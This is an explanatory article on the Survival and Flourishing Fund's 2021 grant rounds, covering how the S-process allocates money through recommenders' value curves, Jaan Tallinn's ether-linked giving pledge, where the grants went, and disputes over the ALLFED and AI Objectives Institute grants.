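# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 grant rounds

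## What the fund is and how it divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants to projects that aim to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It started in 2019, when it took over most of the grantmaking of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports academic research on threats to human survival. SFF's round in the last quarter of that year used its own money and money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (SFF, 2019) lists about $2.0 million in grants, and the people who chose them used a spreadsheet.

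By the second round of 2021, SFF had an app for dividing the budget. Tallinn gave most of the money, and the rest came from two other outside funders, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation. Each funder decides how much weight each recommender gets. Recommenders evaluate applications and each direct a share of the money; each 2021 round had six. SFF runs the rounds and publishes the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) describes itself as "not a grantmaking entity" and its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting many grants that achieve little for the sake of a few that achieve a great deal.

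SFF has no formal tie to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. But most of the second round's six recommenders thought in EA terms, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was one of them and later published a long account of how the round worked. He does not consider himself an effective altruist.

### How a round runs

SFF calls its method the S-process, for "simulation process". Several people enter curves showing how much good a grant of a given size would do, and software uses these curves to divide the budget. Everyone can see how the division would change if a curve changed.

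For the second round, Tallinn picked candidate recommenders, with some input from the other funders, and asked whether they wanted to take part. He chose the final group using a few rules of thumb (a variety of views, a mix of experienced and new recommenders) and some randomness. Applications were due on August 23, 2021. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), the call for applications, invited late submissions but allowed recommenders to ignore them. It also referred applicants to Tallinn's list of priorities.

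In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021), applicants gave a base request that they were fairly sure they could spend, and could add a larger "ambitious" request for the same period. They attached a budget and said how confident they were in it. They also named the smallest grant they would consider and, optionally, a maximum. If the process allocated less than the minimum, the money went to other applicants, as did any amount above the maximum.

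The recommenders met four times, for hours at a time. At the first meeting they discussed who wanted to investigate which organisations and voted on conflicts of interest. A recommender with a conflict could not fund the organisation concerned. Each recommender then went through the list alone and entered first estimates. They spent the later meetings on the discussions they voted most valuable, and the software showed where they disagreed. They could change their curves until late in the last meeting.

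For each applicant, each recommender set the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature between those two points. Together these settings determine a marginal value function, which shows how much good the next dollar to an organisation would do, given what it has already received. With no curvature, the function is a straight line that falls to zero at the last useful dollar. Only the ratios between a recommender's own curves affect that recommender's choices, so doubling all the curves would leave the choices unchanged.

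Alongside the organisations, the list included an entry called "Hold", which stood for keeping money back for later rounds. Recommenders gave it a curve, as they did for each applicant, and money went back to the funders wherever "Hold" ranked above everything else.

The funders set curves over the recommenders to show how much they valued deferring to each. The resulting weights were moderately unequal. In the second round, the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, or about three times as much counting money that went to hold.

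A simulation then divides the budget, without anyone voting on individual grants. The software takes each recommender's turn in rotation, giving $1,000 to whichever applicant ranks highest on that recommender's curves at that moment, until the money runs out. The funders see the result before they commit, and in 2021 they could make final adjustments to the amounts.

Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process and was also a recommender in the second round, thinks this last feature matters a great deal. In a 2026 interview for Austin Chen's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he argued that rich people who want to give money away usually have to find someone they trust with a fortune. With the S-process, they can look at the recommenders' reasoning and the grants that would result, then decide whether to give two million dollars, two hundred thousand, or nothing.

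### A worked example

Suppose a recommender, Rosa, has $300,000 to direct and two applicants, A and B. She values the first dollar to each equally. A can use $200,000 and B can use $1,000,000, and both curves are straight lines.

The software always funds whichever organisation has the higher next-dollar value, which keeps the two values equal. Because both lines are straight and start at the same height, each organisation receives the same fraction of its room, so *a*/200,000 = *b*/1,000,000, where *a* and *b* are the two grants and add up to $300,000. That fraction is one quarter, so A gets $50,000 and B gets $250,000.

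The example changes if A claims that it could use $400,000, or if A keeps its original claim but there is another recommender, Tom, who also has $300,000.

| Who divides the money | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa alone | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Rosa alone, A claims room for $400,000 | about $86,000 | about $214,000 |
| Rosa, and Tom who thinks A worthless | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Rosa, and Tom who agrees with her entirely | $100,000 | $500,000 |
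| Rosa, and Tom who values only A | $200,000 | $300,000 |

A's grant doubles when Tom thinks A is worthless. He gives all his money to B, which moves B further down Rosa's curve, where she values each extra dollar less. She therefore gives A a third of her own money, up from a sixth when she was allocating alone.

This depends on the software evaluating Rosa's curve for B at the total that B has received from everyone. If it counted only her own gifts, she would give A $50,000 whatever Tom did, and A would receive only that amount if Tom put everything into B. SFF's short descriptions don't quite settle the point. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that the algorithm takes turns distributing money from each recommender and uses their marginal value functions to set priorities, which fits either reading. Habryka's remarks to Chen suggest that the total is what counts. He said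 that recommenders rank organisations over a wide range of money partly because others may want to fund the same ones. He also worried that a recommender might rank an organisation low because they expected others to fund it, which would be pointless if other people's gifts didn't count.

### Enthusiasm and consensus

In the table, A receives the same amount whether Tom agrees with Rosa or sees no value in A, because Rosa values A and has enough money to make up the difference. If Tom preferred A to everything else, A would receive more, as much as it can use, and $100,000 of Tom's budget would go back to the funders.

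According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the system by design generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them like, and the results do not represent the group's average opinion. There is a decent case for this, because a committee vote would reject an unusual project that looks promising to one well-informed person but odd to five others.

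Mowshowitz objected that the software could not distinguish "this isn't that great" from "this is actively terrible", because the lowest value a recommender could enter in 2021 was zero. Having six people decide independently also made it more likely that one of them would misjudge a harmful project and fund it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A recommender who foresaw this could try to persuade the others, and several organisations lost support that way. Recommenders could also issue an ultimatum in extreme cases, but nobody tested whether that would work.

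He also noticed that excitement mattered less than SFF's wording suggests. Any recommender with sole charge of the second round's budget would have returned a substantial part of it. With that much money available, an applicant mostly had to persuade one recommender that a grant was better than holding the money, which is much easier than exciting them.

### What the curves reward

According to Mowshowitz, applicants who simply want the largest grant should ask for a lot of money and have a credible story about how they would spend it. He was describing the incentives, not recommending them. This holds in the example, where A raises its grant by about 70% by doubling its claimed room.

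If A's real limit is still $200,000, Rosa's $300,000 achieves about 1.5% less than it did before the inflated claim. The loss is small because the dollars that moved do nearly as much good in one place as in the other. B, which asked for what it could use, gets less money.

The effect is stronger when money is plentiful. Suppose Rosa has $1,000,000 and values every dollar in hold at half the first dollar to A or B. The software now funds each organisation until its next dollar is worth half its first, which on a straight line happens at half the claimed room. A gets $100,000 on its original claim and $200,000 on the doubled one. B gets $500,000 either way, and A's extra $100,000 comes out of hold. Each grant is therefore proportional to the room Rosa believes the organisation has. This example probably describes the second round better, since that round had more money than its recommenders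 wanted to spend.

Rosa does have to believe a large request, because the applicant doesn't set the curve. Recommenders could check the request against the budget and the statement of confidence on the form. They could also have used the curvature setting. If Rosa keeps A's value high until just short of $200,000 and then drops it steeply, A gets nearly everything it can use without inflating anything. Mowshowitz regarded that as a hack, and a rather dishonest one if you take the inputs seriously as estimates. He reports that in practice people anchored on the amounts requested and did not come close to adjusting fully for it.

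The values were also too close together. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates of impact per dollar would differ between organisations by orders of magnitude, but everyone entered something closer to a ranking. This matters for small organisations. If Rosa had rated A's first dollar at ten times B's, A would have received about $182,000 on its original claim and would have had much less reason to exaggerate.

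An organisation that has received more than it needs is under pressure to spend it, because a history of raising and spending money helps it raise more. The recommenders told a few grantees not to feel obliged to spend quickly, but Mowshowitz had no idea whether that would work.

Recommenders, too, can have an incentive to misstate how much they value a grant. Suppose Rosa knows that Tom will put his whole $300,000 into B. She can enter a very low value for B, leave it to him to fund, and raise A's grant from $100,000 to nearly $200,000. Mowshowitz writes that he and the others tried to avoid doing this, even in the last stage, when everyone could see how much money a small change would move. Habryka's safeguard is again to have funders move last, so they can spot a recommender who is gaming the system and give that person less money to direct. This works if funders look closely at the recommendations,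 but doing so takes time they were hoping to save.

### Remedies and later changes

In 2021, SFF was already planning an update to let recommenders enter any curve that never rises. This would handle awkward shapes. For example, a recommender who thinks an organisation has excellent uses for $200,000 and tolerable uses for another $200,000 could draw a curve with a step at $200,000. The update would not address anchoring, since a recommender impressed by a large request could draw a long curve as easily as set a high number.

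Besides better curves, Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers for organisations they thought harmful. The other recommenders would see these numbers and decide how much weight to give them. He also suggested that the process begin by funding whatever most recommenders would fund if each had the whole budget. Recommenders would then have no reason to wait for each other to fund widely liked applicants, because they wouldn't have to spend their own shares on them or worry that no one else would. He admitted that all the mathematical fixes he had tried for the wider problem had horrible strategic incentives. One person's numbers also have no clear relation to another's, which is a problem for any method that adds or averages them. Taking turns avoids this problem because the software compares each recommender's curves only with that recommender's other curves.

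His most practical proposal was to hire people to help the recommenders, who had little time. Most investigations took one person a few hours, and some six- and seven-figure grants went out after remarkably little investigation. The assistants would have looked into every applicant before the recommenders started, put the information into a consistent form, followed up on questions and checked the recommenders' notes for mistakes. He worried that this might lead recommenders to give too much weight to what the assistants could assess.

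SFF has since changed a good deal, partly along these lines. By 2023, recommenders could publicly disown a grant, and the published table showed one asterisk for each objector. No grant received an asterisk that year. In the table in SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Charter Cities Institute has two asterisks next to a recommended $119,000. The asterisks make objections visible, as Mowshowitz wanted, but don't change how much money a grant receives.

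The 2024 round also introduced a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are an equally weighted average of everyone's. This is the closest the process has come so far to taking consensus into account. Suppose Rosa and the Tom who thinks A is worthless agree about B. Their average values A's first dollar at half of B's. With $300,000 and nobody else in the round, the mean recommender would give A nothing, because B's next dollar would still be worth more when the money ran out. Tom's low opinion would therefore count against A. But averaging treats different people's numbers as comparable, which they may not be, and in 2024 the mean recommender accounted for only about 9% of the money recommended ($1.69 million of $19.01 million).

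In the same year SFF added two smaller panels of three recommenders each, one on using AI in ways that protect freedom and one on using it to help the disempowered. Since 2025, some support has come as matching pledges, which pay out in proportion to what other donors give (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). This may slightly discourage inflated requests, since an organisation has to convince other donors as well as SFF's recommenders.

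The largest change for applicants is in how they enter a round. Under the 2026 rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an application is guaranteed a place only if it has won a speculation grant, a quick award from one of a group of trusted individuals chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. A recommender can also admit an application directly, but this is rare. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. These grantors now sift applications before the recommenders start, which is part of what Mowshowitz asked for, though a quick decision to award money is not the same as a researched file on every applicant. Late applications wait for the next round. SFF has also added separate rounds for climate change, human self-enhancement and animal welfare, though in 2021 Mowshowitz would have set aside an animal welfare charity as irrelevant to the fund's purpose.

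Habryka has turned against several of these rules. He complained to Chen that the application is confusing and repetitive, that applicants who are in no hurry must explain why they need money fast, and that SFF wants every recommender to read every application instead of letting them specialise. SFF's published rule, however, only requires recommenders to skim the applications that have a speculation grant. At the time, Habryka was also planning a competing platform, Lightcone Commons, which opened later in 2026. Its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, includes a plan to drop the speculation-grant requirement. Mowshowitz signed up as an evaluator for its first round, of about $20 million. His *Introducing Lightcone Commons* presents the platform as a complement to SFF, in whose rounds he had by then taken part four times.

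## Who gave the money in 2021 and where it went

The Fund recommended $9,756,000 for 28 recipients in the first round of 2021 and $9,609,000 for 17 in the second. The total of $19,365,000 was about three and a half times the $5,425,000 recommended in the two rounds of 2020.

In November 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants still showed the amounts announced for both rounds, although the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) and its announcement for the second round had warned that some grants might fall through and others might be added. The only difference is that the list now puts $253,000 for Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart's work on AI governance under the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which would make 27 recipients in the first round. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the same two totals and describes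 the money as distributed.

Other grants may have been made that never reached the first-round list. Each recommender had an endorsement veto, which could keep a grant off the public list but couldn't stop the funder from making it. SFF promised to eventually publish all of its own grants, endorsed or not, but it wasn't a funder in 2021, so the promise didn't apply to that year's grants. The second-round announcement doesn't mention the veto. In the round after that, SFF instead marked a disputed grant of $100,000 to the Earth Law Center with an asterisk.

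### The funders

| Funder | First half of 2020 | Second half of 2020 | First round of 2021 | Second round of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $920,000 | $2,705,000 | $9,513,000 | $8,859,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | $250,000 | $250,000 | $243,000 | $250,000 |
| Casey and Family Foundation | – | – | – | $500,000 |
| SFF | $650,000 | $650,000 | – | – |
| Total | $1,820,000 | $3,605,000 | $9,756,000 | $9,609,000 |

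Tallinn gave $18,372,000 in 2021, about 95% of the money. His giving through SFF rose by $14.7 million, but the total rose by only $13.9 million because SFF no longer contributed $1.3 million of its own. The only new funder gave $500,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) shows that SFF had been a separate funder in 2020. But its money was not very independent of Tallinn's, because SFF started with about $2 million that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) had received from him.

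McCaleb founded Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, and later co-founded Ripple and Stellar, two payment networks with their own cryptocurrencies. He gave about a quarter of a million dollars in each of four consecutive rounds, which looks like a fixed budget. In the first round of 2021, he split it among seven recipients, in amounts from $14,000 to $82,000. In the second, he gave all of it to BERI's collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

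The Casey and Family Foundation also supported a single recipient, Lightcone Infrastructure. SFF's announcement gives only the foundation's name. The foundation doesn't appear again in SFF's list of grants through 2026, and McCaleb doesn't appear after 2021. Tallinn was the only funder in both 2022 rounds, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022).

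### Tallinn's ether

Most of the evidence suggests that Tallinn's gifts grew because cryptocurrency prices rose. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) announced a commitment for 2020 to 2024 that tied his giving to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. In 2021, for example, he had to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year.

That price was $718.11, so he owed $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports $22 million of "endpoint grants", which are grants to organisations that use the money themselves instead of passing it on. He gave about 50% more than he had promised.

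Because the rule uses the year's lowest price, ether's climb from its low in the first days of January to above $4,800 in November added nothing to what he owed for 2021. He owed more because ether had risen during 2020, from about $100 in March to over $700 by the end of December. At $100, the same rule would have required only $2 million.

SFF's forecasts also suggest that grants grew because the budget had already grown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) told applicants to expect $2.5 million to $3 million in total. SFF expected to grant $9 million to $10 million in the first round of 2021 and $8 million to $12 million in the second, and both totals fell within those ranges. If unusually good applications had caused the increase, SFF would probably have underestimated the totals, as it did in both rounds of 2020.

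Tallinn's giving continued to roughly track the price of ether. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that ether's lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, which put his commitment at $42 million, and that he funded $51 million of endpoint grants. Between 2021 and 2024, his commitment nearly tripled and his giving somewhat more than doubled.

Rising cryptocurrency prices don't automatically produce larger grants. McCaleb's fortune also came from cryptocurrency, but his gifts through SFF stayed at the same level. Tallinn had committed to a giving rule before prices rose, and then chose to give more than it required. The rule doesn't indicate how much ether he owned or whether he sold any to pay for the grants.

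By April 2022, Tallinn thought that the S-process alone could not handle the amounts he would owe if the price of ether held. Ether then cost about $2,900. At that price, he would have owed roughly $58 million a year, six times the size of an SFF round. The price fell below $1,000 that June.

Tallinn's 2021 total of $22 million and the $18.4 million he gave through SFF don't cover the same payments, so the $3.6 million difference isn't the amount he gave elsewhere. His total includes $1.9 million for organisations that make their own smaller grants, among them the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. SFF's two rounds recommended $2.8 million of his money for those two funds alone. At least $0.9 million must therefore be missing from his total, probably because he paid some of the second-round grants in 2022.

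### What the money paid for

The table below covers every grant in both rounds, in thousands of dollars. It combines different funders' gifts to the same recipient. The categories are approximate because many of these organisations do several kinds of work.

| Kind of work | First round | Second round | Recipients and their totals for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 2,098 | 2,873 | Center on Long-Term Risk 1,218; David Krueger's group 1,000; Andrew Critch at CHAI 898; Ought 542; BERI with CHAI 498; AI Objectives Institute 485; AI Safety Support 200; AI Safety Camp 130 |
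| AI governance and forecasting | 676 | 708 | GovAI 608; AI Impacts 303; Trager and Barnhart 253; Convergence's AI Clarity project 103; Modeling Cooperation 83; Research on AI & International Relations 34 |
| Catastrophic risks in general | 1,525 | 979 | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) 1,154; BERI with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute 495; BERI with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative 347; Legal Priorities Project 265; Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk 145, and BERI's work with it 37; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 48; Convergence 13 |
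| Policy and government | 1,321 | 885 | Alpenglow 1,898; All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations 171; Charter Cities Institute 137 |
| Rationality and EA communities | 2,635 | 880 | Center for Applied Rationality 1,207; LessWrong 1,055; Lightcone Infrastructure 880; Generation Pledge 291; Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research 82 |
| Regranting | 675 | 2,231 | Long-Term Future Fund 2,092; EA Infrastructure Fund 699; Emergent Ventures India 115 |
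| Science, education and other | 826 | 1,053 | New Science 698; Topos Institute 450; Expii 388; Moonlight Institute 127; European Biostasis Foundation 103; Viento 102; Laboratory for Social Minds 11 |
| Total | 9,756 | 9,609 | |

About a third of the money, $6.4 million, went directly to work on AI. That understates AI's share, because the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Humanity Institute also supported AI research. But even if every regrant and every grant for catastrophic risks in general had gone to AI, the share would only have been 61%. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share much higher in 2025, at roughly 85%, or about $29 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

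Rationality and EA communities received 27% of the money in the first 2021 round and 9% in the second, while regranting (giving money to another fund, which then makes its own smaller grants) rose from 7% to 23%. The second round had fewer, larger grants. Its median recipient got $500,000, compared with about $200,000 in the first round, where three recipients got less than $20,000 each. In both rounds, the five largest recipients received a little over half the money.

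Five recipients appear in both rounds. Four of them received more the second time:

- ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, went from $175,000 to $979,000.
- The Long-Term Future Fund went from $675,000 to $1,417,000.
- GovAI went from $17,000 to $591,000, or from $270,000 if Trager and Barnhart's grant counts as GovAI's.
- New Science, which supports research in the life sciences outside the usual academic institutions, went from $198,000 to $500,000.

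Alpenglow, a British think tank on extreme risks now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received $1,013,000 in the first round and $885,000 in the second. LessWrong's team also received money in both rounds, the second time as Lightcone Infrastructure.

Many recipients were projects without charity status, so a registered charity took the grant on their behalf. SFF's tables list this charity and the recipient in separate columns, and confusing the two would give wrong totals for each organisation. The Centre for Effective Altruism took about $5.3 million, or 27% of the year's money, on behalf of Alpenglow, GovAI and the two EA funds, although SFF's process had no formal tie to EA.

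### Who recommended the grants

Four of the first round's six recommenders agreed to let SFF name them: Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka and Adam Marblestone. In the second round, Beth Barnes, Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. Only Habryka is on both public lists, so the change of panel may explain some of the difference between the rounds. The full overlap between the panels can't be known because the other recommenders are anonymous.

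Some recommenders had close ties to recipients. Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI and received $303,000 in the round she helped evaluate. Habryka ran LessWrong, another recipient. If the first round had the same conflict-of-interest rule as the second, other recommenders must have supported those grants.

Critch's case is different because he helped create the system. He established SFF with Tallinn's support, co-developed the S-process and co-founded BERI. His research at CHAI received the first round's fifth-largest recommendation, $898,000, and BERI was the receiving charity for another $1.6 million over the year. None of this shows that anyone treated these applicants too generously. Tallinn already knew and trusted many of them, and the grants were partly meant to fund people he trusted. But outsiders can't check whether applicants were favored, because the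 2021 tables don't show which recommenders supported which grants. SFF's 2025 table is somewhat more detailed, dividing each recommendation by panel, though still not by person.

### Krueger's group, GovAI and Ought since 2021

In the first round, SFF recommended $1 million for a group that David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, was setting up at the University of Cambridge. SFF lists no later grant to the group. Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal, where he works at Mila, a large AI research institute.

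GovAI was becoming independent during 2021. In the first round, SFF listed it as part of the Future of Humanity Institute, with BERI as the receiving charity. In the second, SFF listed it separately, and the Centre for Effective Altruism received its grant. The move was fortunate, since Oxford closed the institute in 2024. GovAI now has its own American charity and still gets money through SFF: $756,000 in 2025, nearly all of it as a matching pledge, and $826,000 in the main round of 2026, about a third as a matching pledge.

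Ought built tools that use language models to help people reason and do research. According to SFF, its support for Ought began with $250,000 in the last quarter of 2019, of which $100,000 was SFF's own money and $150,000 came from Tallinn. After the $542,000 it received in 2021, Ought received one more grant, $358,000 in the first half of 2023. Its best-known product, a research assistant called Elicit, became a separate company that year.

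### 2021 among SFF's other years

Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* has a copy of SFF's home page from February 2026, with rounded totals for each year through 2025. The 2026 figure excludes that year's themed rounds.

| Year | Total | Funders besides Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2 million | SFF |
| 2020 | $5 million | SFF, McCaleb |
| 2021 | $20 million | McCaleb, Casey and Family Foundation |
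| 2022 | $16 million | none |
| 2023 | $33 million | Future of Life Institute |
| 2024 | $41 million | Future of Life Institute, Blake Borgeson |
| 2025 | $35 million | none |
| 2026 (main round) | $63.6 million | Dustin Moskovitz |

SFF's giving grew faster in 2021 than in any other year in the table. It may have fallen less in 2022 than the table shows, because SFF's announcements for that year's two rounds add up to $18 million, not $16 million.

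The 2024 total isn't directly comparable with 2021 either, because it includes about $16.6 million from the Initiative Committee, a small group that makes grants without taking applications. The S-process accounted for about $24 million in 2024, not much more than in 2021. By then a large part of Tallinn's giving was outside the S-process, which fits his doubts about how much money it could handle.

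The jump in 2026 had a different cause from the one in 2021. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, accounted for about $29 million of the main round, and Tallinn for about $34 million, roughly what he gave in 2025.

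## Disputed grants in the second round

### Too much money

Mowshowitz thought the second round had too much money for its applicants. Any one recommender would have sent back a good part of the budget, but together they spent nearly all of it because each found some projects worthwhile that the others didn't.

This made the test close to pass or fail. According to Mowshowitz, recommenders asked whether a project fitted a cause they cared about, whether its staff could be trusted to carry it out, whether it might backfire, and whether anything about it made them uncomfortable. Applications that passed usually got money. When there was enough money for two good projects, it hardly mattered which was better, though that is the main question for a small donor who can fund only one.

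The pass-or-fail test's reliability depended on the checks behind it, but recommenders had only a few hours for most of these checks and relied on reputation instead. According to Mowshowitz, a single vague sentence doubting an applicant's competence could do a lot of damage, and applicants the recommenders already knew had an advantage.

Ozzie Gooen, who had been a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund earlier that year, replied that more money was still useful. That fund's plans support his view. In spring 2021 it expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and it didn't yet have the money. He and Mowshowitz could both be right, because a field can have too few organisations ready for half a million dollars while many individuals could still use $20,000. Six busy people who meet four times would struggle to find those individuals.

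Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, describes "an embarrassment of riches" in the 2024 round, with more than twice as many applications as in 2021 and better ones. He partly credits the new requirement for a speculation grant, which filtered out weak applications. He now knew he would run out of money before he ran out of projects he was eager to fund, so he was no longer likely to support an application that was merely better than nothing. In 2021 he had been content to hold money back, but by 2024 he expected advanced AI soon and thought donors should spend much faster.

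He had more applications to evaluate, well over 100, but no more time to do it. He read most of them once and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone with anyone. He was most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, and he admits that this favours insiders. Many applicants asked for far more than they had ever spent, a tactic he had told them in 2021 would work. He went through the list again to reward modest requests, and he knew that a large request had backfired with at least one recommender.

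In hindsight, the case for saving more money in 2021 looks stronger, since a marginal dollar saved then could have gone to a better project in 2024. But some of the good applicants in 2024 may have existed only because someone had funded them, or trained their staff, when the field was smaller. Nobody can tell from the totals which effect was larger.

### ALLFED

ALLFED received $979,000, more than five times its first-round grant. It studies foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. These foods might keep people alive if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun for years.

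Part of its case was a cost-effectiveness model. In the final version, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared spending on these foods with spending on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people. They concluded that spending on the foods was probably more cost-effective.

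Critics had raised four doubts about an earlier version, from around 2018:

- The range for the yearly risk of nuclear war went up to 7%. At that rate you'd expect a war about every 14 years, and there had been none in more than 70.
- A nuclear war might not cause a nuclear winter. David Denkenberger, who leads ALLFED, put the chance of a near-complete collapse of existing crops at only about 20% even after a full-scale war, or about half if the attackers aimed to kill as many people as possible.
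- Slow climate change might do little damage to the food supply, because farming would improve over the same century. Denkenberger largely agreed, and said sudden shocks were much the greater danger.
- It was unclear how papers and workshops would save anyone. Denkenberger hoped that governments would find ALLFED's work in a crisis, or hear of it through the press and personal contacts.

The first doubt came up again, more sharply, in the SFF round. ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates for the yearly risk of war. Mowshowitz reported the complaint that it was invalid to apply this average over many years, because each year without a war is evidence for the lower estimates. Someone had also pointed out the mistake to ALLFED, which hadn't fixed it.

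Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Mowshowitz's account, gave an example that makes the problem easy to see. Suppose the yearly risk is either 20% or 1%, and you think these are equally likely. The average is 10.5%. If you apply that average to each of the next ten years, you get a 67% chance of at least one war:

1 − 0.895¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

But the risk is never actually 10.5%. If it is 20%, the chance of war within ten years is about 89%, and if it is 1%, the chance is about 10%. The right answer is the average of those two results:

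½(1 − 0.8¹⁰) + ½(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.49

(The 45% in Finnveden's comment is a slip.) The first method fails because it never updates on the evidence. After ten peaceful years, the probability that you live in the 20% world has dropped from 50% to about 11%, so your estimate for the eleventh year should be about 3%.

ALLFED at first denied that it had made a mistake. Its estimate came from a fault tree, which breaks an accidental war into a chain of steps, such as a false alarm reaching the highest level and a leader deciding to launch. Some of these steps had never happened, and the probabilities assigned to them in the underlying study already reflected that. Lowering the final figure because there had been no war would therefore count the same evidence twice. ALLFED added that one of its co-authors had done the update separately, from a different starting point, and had reached a similar figure.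 It also argued that its conclusion would hold even if the risk were much lower.

The point about double counting is fair for the past, but it doesn't address Finnveden's point about the future. Even if an average is exactly right for next year, it will be too high for the following year if next year is peaceful. Denkenberger had conceded around 2018 that decades of peace would cut off the top of the range, but he kept the range, partly because the model left out other ways a war could start.

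In March 2022 ALLFED corrected the model, and Mowshowitz added a postscript to his account. The new version accounts for 47 years without a nuclear war and lowers the risk further with each future peaceful year. Denkenberger and colleagues put the risk of an accidental war between the United States and Russia at 0.76% for 2022 and an average of about 0.6% a year over the following half-century. Before the 47 years are counted, their published parameters imply a risk of about 2%. If ALLFED was right about double counting, the new figure may be slightly too low. Denkenberger and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks and any war involving China to avoid overclaiming.

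The correction cut the estimated risk of war to a third of its former level, but the lead of resilient foods over AGI safety was too large for this to change the conclusion. In the version of the model that uses a survey of researchers, the next dollar still does more good for resilient foods than for AGI safety with about 98% confidence, and the hundred-millionth dollar does so with about 84%. On average, the next dollar for resilient foods does 400 times as much good as a dollar for AGI safety in that version, and 100 times as much in the version with Anders Sandberg's inputs.

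The lead deserves more suspicion than the war estimate. A quarter of the 32 researchers surveyed replied, including two who had co-written the paper. On average, respondents thought a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of the value of humanity's long-term future, while Sandberg estimated 7%. They thought ALLFED's work so far had reduced that loss by 4%, while Sandberg estimated 0.4%. Denkenberger had called the earlier survey's averages for this a little high. The recommenders argued over the war estimate, which was one of the firmer numbers in the model, but the sixfold and tenfold differences in the other estimates mattered more.

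The high value of the next dollar also depends on past spending being low. The model assumes that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to total past spending. The paper's estimate of that spending is under $1 million, most of it volunteers' time. SFF's two grants in 2021 came to $1,154,000. On the model's assumption, spending them would at least halve the value of the next dollar, which would still leave a very large lead if the rest of the model is right.

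The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, later made this paper its first project, with reports by three named experts. The recommenders did not have those reports. They had a model with a known flaw, a team that was defending it, and a decent argument that almost nobody else was working on the problem. Funding ALLFED on that basis seems reasonable. A grant of nearly a million dollars is harder to defend, though the correction suggests that ALLFED would eventually listen to criticism.

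### The AI Objectives Institute

The AI Objectives Institute received $485,000 through the Foresight Institute. Mowshowitz considered it the only funded organisation that was actively harmful. He thought some of its research on how to make AI do what people want was worthwhile, but that the rest of its agenda outweighed this. Some other recommenders worried that its political focus would spread to AI safety as a whole. Mowshowitz objected to the agenda itself, and to giving influence to people he thought were badly wrong about important things. He didn't explain his reasons at length, so they are hard to assess.

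He would have used an endorsement veto, as recommenders could in the first round, but the second panel, including him, had unanimously given up this right.

The veto was an odd way to oppose a harmful grant, because under the rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) it only kept the grant off the public list. If Mowshowitz had vetoed this grant, the institute might have received the same $485,000 with fewer people knowing about it. The veto still had some merit, because a place on SFF's list helps an organisation raise money elsewhere, and a recommender may not want to lend their name to that. But a recommender can also distance themselves from a grant by publishing an objection beside it, as SFF later allowed, without hiding the grant.

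A rough calculation shows why the unilateralist's curse worried Mowshowitz. If six recommenders each independently have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one will want to fund it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If a grant needed two supporters, the chance would be about 11%.

The real figure was probably lower than 47%, because the recommenders talked to each other and could change their minds. But discussion didn't stop this grant, even though Mowshowitz objected strongly and others shared some of his concern.

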